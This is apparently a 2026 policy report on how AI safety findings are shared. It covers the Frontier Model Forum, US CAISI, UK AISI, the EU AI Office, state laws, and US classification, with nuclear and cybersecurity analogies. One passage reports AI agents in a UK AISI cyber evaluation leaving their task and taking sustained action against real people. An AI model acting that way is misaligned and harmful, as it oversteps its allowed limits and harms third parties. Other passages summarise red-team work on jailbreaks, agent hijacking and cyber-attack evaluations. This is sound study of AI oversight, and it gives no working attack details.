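In February 2026 the FMF described the first year's results in its *Progress Update*. It has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot see whether members ever have to share a finding, or what happens to a member that misuses a shared finding.

| Question | What the FMF reports | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Did members share? | Yes, in the three categories | Who the members are, but not which of them contributed |
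| What did they exchange? | Flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols | No list, count or dated example |
| Did anyone act on it? | Members improved the safety and security of their models | No named model or safeguard that changed |
| Is the channel secure? | Its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law | No published audit |
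| What else came of it? | Guidance and test datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses | The FMF planned to say more later in 2026 |

The FMF's account is plausible, especially for jailbreaks, which are easy to pass on and test. But the FMF depends on its members, and it gives no example of one company warning another about a dangerous capability. Each year, it could publish the number of items shared in each category and the percentage that led another member to change something. An attacker could learn almost nothing from these figures.

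### Sharing is not reporting

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continually, usually by choice, and in several directions. An incident report goes one way, to a government authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and is usually required by law. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum said it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

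The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wants to keep sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators, because it expects companies to share less if telling a rival about a problem can trigger a duty to tell a regulator. This is a reasonable worry, though the FMF's members are also the companies that would have to report. Legislators could address it by basing the duty only on what happened, so that a company would have to file the same report whether or not it had warned its rivals.

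Under this distinction, a dangerous ability found in a planned test is not an incident, so the developer may have no duty to report it. The FMF also warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is responsible for receiving it or acting on it, much as happened with the CIA's cables in 2000.

### Developers outside the agreement

According to Just Security, the FMF's members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies. Reflection is therefore not a member, nor are Chinese developers such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3. Smaller developers may gain the most from shared results because they can afford fewer testers.

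In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. In May it was still working on this, and its page on the programme, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists no later update. There is no public evidence so far of any exchange with a non-member.

Letting in more companies would add people who might leak a jailbreak. The FMF could start by sending outsiders a narrower selection, such as flaws that members have already fixed. Sharing with Chinese companies would be much harder. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the FMF's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under export control and antitrust law.

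### Cooperation against copying

The best-known case of cooperation through the FMF concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors whose distillation violated the three companies' terms of service.

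AI companies have good reasons to share information about competitors that copy their models. Each company loses money when its model is copied, and it can share useful information about the copier, such as the accounts and network addresses it used, without admitting that its own safety testing went wrong. Copying is also a safety concern, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards.

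Even in this case, the companies cooperated less than Bloomberg's headline suggests. Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. The episode shows that rivals will exchange some information about a common adversary, but it is weak evidence that they would share an embarrassing test result.

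### Nuclear plants and their grades

American nuclear companies share unflattering results with each other, a practice that began after a reactor designer failed to pass on a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut off emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake could do serious damage, but the company did not alert its other customers. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

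The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each site roughly every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but gives them to chief executives. In his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives everyone's grades by name. The industry's mutual insurer also receives the grades and uses them in setting premiums.

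Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, and average output rose from under 60% of capacity in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because federal regulators also demanded more after 1979 and many plants changed hands. Its inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage.

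Outsiders can check very little of what members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) share with each other. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) from the public, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The regulator could still read those reports, whereas the FMF has described no arrangement that gives a regulator similar access to its members' exchanges.

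Nuclear companies had unusually strong reasons to help each other. They believed another accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. Federal law also requires the owners of every large reactor to help pay for a serious accident at any one of them, at a cost that can exceed $100 million per reactor. In the terms of the earlier example, this raises the share of a rival's harm that the finder bears. Most of the companies were also regional monopolies when INPO began, so they did not lose customers to the plants they helped.

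### Warnings about cyber attacks

Banks, power companies and other industries run centres through which members warn each other about cyber attacks. Antitrust fears also held back some of this sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said antitrust law should not prevent it, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted such exchanges from antitrust law and protected companies from liability.

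The government also set up a free system that passes technical signs of an attack, called indicators, automatically between agencies and companies. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for its use:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
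| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The totals depended heavily on single contributors. The number fell sharply in 2022 after one federal participant, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped contributing. FedScoop reports that the participant cited unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the items available to all participants. Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had earlier found limited progress on quality. The private participants who spoke to the inspectors in 2025 called the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants they approached gave any feedback.

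The law's protections were in force throughout the decline, so they were not enough to make companies take part. The inspectors blamed the government for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. Their audits covered only the government's system, and the industries' own centres may have done better.

The protections are now precarious because the law has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026) and its latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Long-term renewal is deadlocked because Senator Rand Paul insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry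 groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The law was written for conventional cybersecurity and, in Just Security's reading, does not cover the new AI risks.

### Whether AI companies have the same incentives

When AI companies share information about jailbreaks and attackers, they are in much the same position as banks facing a common gang of hackers. Each company can use the information immediately, and an outsider is largely to blame for the problem. The FMF also has an advantage over the government's system, because its six members can notice if one of them takes information but never shares any. This would be harder with 100 members, which is another reason to expand slowly.

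Capability findings are more like the grades given by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but AI companies have weaker incentives to share them. A disaster involving one company's model would probably bring tighter rules for all of them, so they have some interest in each other's safety. But they compete for the same customers, and a company might expect to gain business from a rival's failure. AI companies also don't share the cost of each other's accidents, as nuclear companies do, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does not inspect or grade its members. A disaster could also come from a developer outside the FMF.

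An antitrust exemption would reduce the legal risk of sharing results, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to share them. Insurers could provide a reason by charging less to developers that exchange their results and let specialists from other companies examine their tests. Rees found that nuclear executives responded to seeing their company ranked below its rivals, and the chief executives of AI companies might too.

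Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might take on some of this work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are modelling it on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA answers to a federal regulator, most brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and it can fine or expel them.

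INPO's experience suggests that pressure from other companies may not be enough without a regulator behind it. During the 1980s INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

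## Giving results to governments, and sharing between governments

No AI regulator yet has the role that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had for nuclear plants. Developers give results to several government offices, partly by choice and partly because the law requires it. CAISI in the United States and the UK AISI test models under voluntary agreements. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from companies that offer advanced models in the European Union. California takes reports through its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. New York plans to open a similar channel in January 2027.

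| Recipient | What it gets | When | Who reads it | What protects it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Access to models, often with safeguards removed | Before and after release | Its own staff and specialists from other agencies | The agreement with each company, and classified testing if needed | Reports of weaknesses to the company, and a few public assessments |
| UK AISI | Access to models, trial versions of filters and internal documents | Before and after release | Its own staff | The agreement with each company | Reports of weaknesses to the company, and some public accounts |
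| EU AI Office | A full report on each model | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Its own staff and experts it appoints | Confidentiality rules in the AI Act | Questions or orders to the company, which may also have to publish a summary |
| California | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and incident reports | Usually every three months, and within 15 days of discovering an incident | Emergency staff with a need to know | An exemption from public records requests | Yearly anonymous figures on incidents, from 2027 |

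### Testing by agreement

The best evidence that government testers' findings reach people who can act on them comes from the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's filters against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute trial versions of the filters, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many dangerous questions. OpenAI strengthened the filters after each round, and the two teams met about once a week.

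UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, seven described universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed all seven before release.

CAISI worked separately on the same product's security and found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Its testers then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

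Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes documents about known weaknesses in its filters and let them see the scores the filters assigned, so that they didn't have to search for flaws blindly. After one jailbreak, the company redesigned its safeguards because a narrow fix would not have stopped related attacks.

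Both accounts come from companies that wanted to look cooperative, but they include dates, numbers and specific fixes, which the FMF's account of its own exchange lacks. They mostly concern flaws the developer could fix alone, and neither describes an institute passing a capability finding to a DNA company or a health ministry, which would be a harder test of the channel.

CAISI extended its agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Public information about this work is scarce. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported within a week that the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement of the agreements. In June the administration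 stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, although assessments of Chinese models have appeared since.

### A joint test of a Chinese model

One of those assessments was a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 27 July. Publishing them would let anyone run a copy and could not be undone. The two institutes published preliminary results on 23 July.

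The evaluators needed no special agreement to test Kimi K3, because it was already public, but its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark, a model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages into a working attack. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest openly available model for cyber attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

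The other main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The results were:

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once somebody had given it access. They noted that the simulation had no human defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

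The published assessment includes scores, margins of error and the computing limit for each attempt, but no transcripts or attack code. This is close to what the FMF would put in its first tier. The assessment also states that the institutes tested the US models with their safeguards switched off. Without that information, a reader might think the public versions would carry out the same attacks.

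Hospital security staff could therefore learn, four days before Kimi K3's weights were due to be released, that the free model could sometimes take over a poorly defended network. They would not have learned which weaknesses to fix first. The estimate of the model's overall cyber ability was also based only on ExploitBench.

Kimi K3 was an easy case for cooperation because the test file contained no secrets that an American company had entrusted to either institute. The institutes had tested unreleased American models together in late 2024, when both governments were encouraging such work, but by the autumn of 2026 joint testing of such models had become much more difficult.

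### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this was "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

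The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October report that developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the interruption lasted 17 days and warn that the institute can no longer assume it will get such access.

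The White House's reason for going first also applies to Britain, where hospitals and banks need time to repair their systems before a model that is good at hacking becomes public. If one government reviews a model until shortly before release, its allies get the warning too late to make these repairs.

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed this as one of ten gaps in British law. The report added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that they will act when the institute disagrees with their assessment. UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. A British law would also be difficult to enforce against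 a US company whose government had told it to wait.

### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most leading developers have agreed to show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drew up its chapter on safety and security. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show compliance in another way.

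A signatory has to give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. In the report, the company explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable and describes its evaluations, their results and its safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of what testers entered and what the model produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. Choosing examples at random helps prevent a company from showing only reassuring ones, but five examples from a large test could easily leave out a rare, dangerous answer.

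The company may black out parts of the report only if a national security law that applies to the company requires it. If the US government classifies more results, an American company might therefore have to send Brussels a report without its most serious findings. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one, by which time the model may already be on sale. If the public needs information to assess or reduce the risks, the company publishes a summary, but it can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

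The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, have a model taken off the market and fine the company, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began.

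The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There is little public evidence yet of what the office does with model reports, or whether one has ever led a company to change a safeguard. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. That happened shortly before enforcement began, so it reflects the old arrangement more than the new one.

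### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets different rules for results depending on who will use the model. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines these risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example through expert help with a biological weapon.

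The developer confidentially sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from a model it uses internally. It does this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and people cannot obtain the summaries through a public records request. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets.

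The law also has unusually clear rules on redaction. A developer can remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so outsiders can at least see that something is missing. It must also keep the full version for five years.

But the developer does not have to send California the full version. If it blacks out the paragraph on biology in its public summary, a European official would normally still get to read that paragraph, while California officials might not see it until somebody sued. CAISI might have the finding, but only if the company chose to share it.

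Incident reports are unlikely to fill this gap. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified on that ground. A dangerous ability found in a planned test would not qualify either. According to The Straits Times, the federal government's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, but that requirement also covers incidents, not ordinary test results.

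Nobody outside the state government and the companies can yet tell how well the confidential channel works. California's first yearly report is due in 2027 and will cover incidents without naming the companies. The law does not require any public account of the quarterly summaries, not even the number received.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no track record yet. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish a yearly report. Financial supervisors have long experience of handling companies' confidential files, but they will have to hire people who understand virology tests.

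### Share, withhold or decide case by case

Once a government has a result, it must decide whether to tell other governments. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the wider network of national AI institutes. It begins with information that would be useful to share and asks two questions about it:

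- Does it include sensitive research or a company's proprietary information?
- If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models or threaten national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either answer is yes, it withholds the information from the network for now, though it may still tell a trusted ally directly. It decides other cases individually. Thurnherr lists evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents as information to share, and model weights and reports of cyber break-ins at AI companies as information to withhold. Detailed evaluation methods fall in between, because they could help other institutes run the tests but might also help an attacker.

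Thurnherr would withhold the result of a test on an unreleased model from the network before release, because a leak could help the developer's competitors and make the developer lose trust in the institute. After release, whether to share the result would be decided case by case.

Suppose UK AISI had run the invented trial in which a model helped beginners with a laboratory task. The proposal treats a result as one item, though Thurnherr recommends finer categories. Applied to separate parts of the file, it might work like this:

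| Part | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| General design of the trial | Share | Share |
| Overall scores | Withhold from the network, and perhaps tell a close ally | Decide case by case, with good reasons to share |
| Scores for each step | Withhold | Decide case by case, with more caution |
| Details of the elicitation method | Decide case by case | Decide case by case |
| Wording that defeats the filter | Withhold | Withhold, at least until every affected company has fixed it |

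Even before release, the institute could explain how to run such a trial without mentioning that it had a worrying result. Other institutes could then test models they had access to.

The proposal protects companies better than it protects the public. A commercial secret usually becomes less valuable once the product is on sale, but a way past the filter becomes more dangerous, because strangers can then use it. The proposal would also withhold warnings from most other governments before release, when they would benefit most because they still have time to prepare.

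A better rule would depend on whether the other government can do something useful before the release date. A government with a laboratory that could develop a test for the pathogen in question needs at least a general warning, while one that could not act on the result can wait. The sharing institute could agree with each developer in advance that it may send such warnings, so that it would not have to choose between warning an ally and keeping its access to the next model. Thurnherr notes that the companies' trust would matter less if institutes gained the power to demand information.

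### What the international network has exchanged

The United States hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members agreed to share research, the results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate", which commits them to very little. The group has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

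Almost all of the network's public work is on methods. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the network's third exercise, in which institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. Participants included the European Commission and eight countries, among them Britain, Japan and Kenya, and they aimed to align their approaches. According to NIST, the network has also published a list of key practices and open questions. UK AISI reports that members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

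This work is useful, but there is no public example of the network sharing a restricted finding about an unreleased model. Some sharing may happen in private, particularly between close allies. Two governments can also agree on who will read a file much more easily than ten can. On 13 October 2026, just after the dispute with Washington, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information on frontier AI risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), puts sharing information first.

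Institutes also have a reason to keep some test questions from each other. Scale AI built DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark, in partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes a Scale executive on the importance of holding back the data, since models do misleadingly well on tests they have already seen. Each additional institute with a copy slightly raises the risk that models will see the questions. An institute could instead run the test for a partner and send back the scores.

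### One expert recipient or several

A developer could soon be explaining the same biological evaluation result to officials in Washington, London, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. Few of them will know enough virology to notice a badly designed trial. A single expert office could examine the whole file, compare it with other companies' results and write suitable versions for the other officials. It would also be more likely to notice when one jailbreak works on several companies' models.

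CAISI is the obvious candidate to receive evaluation results in the United States. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary government contact for testing. Transformer reports that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but only about $15 million in funding this year. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

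CAISI's recent history is also a good argument against relying on one office. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to the June 2026 decision to force Anthropic's most advanced models off the market, although it had apparently tested them days before. Nobody in the government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In April, the White House removed its newly chosen head after four days. If only one office receives a finding, whoever controls that office can keep the finding from everyone else. The Justice Department office that made itself the gatekeeper for FBI intelligence in the 1990s did something similar without ill intent.

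A second team can also find what the first one misses. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Limits on what CAISI was free to publish may partly explain this. Still, the difference suggests American users would have been less safe if CAISI, their own government's institute, had been the only tester.

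But each additional recipient is another place the results can be stolen from, and an office that collects every company's results is an especially attractive target. In January 2024 hackers got into an online system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses. The system still held these files even though Congress had let the programme that collected them lapse six months earlier. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but it had to warn the plants that their files might have been stolen.

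People who argue for "several recipients" can mean two different arrangements. Suppose there are files from five companies, and each office that holds any of them has an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in each year.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one file | Chance of losing all five | Average number of files exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office holds all five | 2% | 2% | 0.10 |
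| Five offices hold one each | 9.6% | Almost zero | 0.10 |
| Three offices each hold all five | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.29 |

Dividing the files among offices prevents one enormous loss but leaves the average loss unchanged, while giving every office a full set nearly triples it. In practice, a full set would also attract better hackers, so the 2% figure would be too low for any office that held one.

Testing institutes have to guard against harm from their own tests as well as theft. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and brought in the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most work around the end of September, with tighter limits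 on internet access and live monitoring. If UK AISI, the world's best-funded institute, had this much to fix, smaller ones should probably not run the same tests or store the results.

The strongest arrangement would probably have two expert institutes in different countries test the most capable models separately. Each would keep its own findings and could read the other's on request, without keeping a copy. Regulators such as the AI Office can demand answers but don't need to store a working jailbreak, so they could inspect the most dangerous pages on the developer's computers. State offices and other governments would get a version tailored to the actions they can take, and the name of someone who has read the rest.

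## Classifying results: the United States in 2026

Most of the arrangements described so far depend on a promise of confidentiality. A government can also classify a finding, so that an official or contractor who discloses it without permission can lose their job and, in many cases, go to prison. In June 2026 the US government ordered a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber attacks.

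### What classification does to a finding

President Obama set the general rules for classification in Executive Order 13526 in 2009. An official with classification authority may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into a listed category, such as weaknesses in important systems or the development of weapons of mass destruction. The official chooses one of three levels (confidential, secret or top secret) according to how bad the damage could be. Anyone who repeats the classified information in a new document, such as a summary or an email, must mark that document as classified too.

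A person can read the finding only with a clearance at that level, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and the process often takes months. A company needs the government's approval to keep classified files in its offices. Many researchers at the leading AI developers are not US citizens, so the engineer who built a filter might be unable to read the report on how it failed. British testers could read the report only if an American official approved its release to Britain.

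The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A developer may therefore publish its own test results even if the NSA has secretly reached the same results. But an employee who has read both would have to avoid confirming the secret results, and the easiest way to do that is to discuss neither.

In the invented cyber test, a model took over a server through an unknown flaw in 7 of 20 attempts. If the NSA had run this test and classified the report, it could not simply email a copy to the maker of the flawed program. Somebody would have to write an unclassified version that named the flaw and left out the model and the prompts. The maker could then repair the program about as fast as it could have with the full report. But a university statistician who doubted the success rate could not find out that it came from only 20 attempts.

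### The events of June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. Agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

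Those two words don't give anyone a right to see anything. Unlike the 2012 tearline directive, the order sets no deadline for answering a request, no duty to give reasons for a refusal and no right of appeal. It also doesn't make clear who decides what is appropriate. In a released letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took the order to give that choice to the NSA director (Senator Budd's office, 2026), but the relevant sentence may cover only the threshold.

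The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them. It stated that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing. The order did not mention CAISI, but it required the agencies to consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of these officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials believed the order had given CAISI's job to a new group.

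Three days later the government forced Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. The fullest account is in a court brief by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law, which the bureau had never used to control access to a model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an AI newsletter article, describes the directive as restricting the models to citizens. Anthropic suspended access worldwide. The government first let a group of unnamed partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again on 1 July.

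Public accounts describe the government's concern only in general terms. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) mentions a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. Neither identifies what test result, if any, prompted the directive, or what change satisfied the government. Customers lost access to the models for nearly three weeks, and outsiders still can't tell whether the withdrawal prevented an attack or was a mistake.

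The government used export controls for this, and there is no public evidence that it had classified the underlying finding. But the case shows how much can depend on a finding that outsiders cannot examine.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The order did not require the White House to publish the details.

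People briefed on the meetings told the press some of the framework's contents, and Protect Democracy summarises these reports in its brief. The framework apparently covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, and excludes open-source models. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review, during which a company would have to restrict its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log every use.

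If these reports are right, the framework applies the need-to-know principle to the people who built the model. This would reduce the risk of theft during the review, but it could also slow down the company's own safety staff, who might otherwise spend the month looking for problems.

An unnamed White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. By 1 September it had received no records, and it sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

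Two weeks later, the White House science office made the first release, of 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely blacked out and could learn little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The group then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials still declined to produce the key documents.

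Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October, which came with an index of what it was holding back:

| Records | Pages | Stated grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and internal advice |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal advice |
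| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The suit has therefore produced the framework's title, date and length, but none of its text. The government said it could not separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

The national security exemption applies only to records that the government has properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the framework later. The general rules allow classification even after someone has requested a record, if a senior official takes part in the decision on each document. The messages to companies are even harder to explain, because nobody may send classified information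 by ordinary email. The companies may have had secure accounts, or the government may have classified the messages after sending them.

The government has a fairly good reason to withhold the partners' names. Each partner may hold a powerful model that the public can't yet use, so a published list would help thieves choose a target. The government's stated reason is that it drew the partners from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence.

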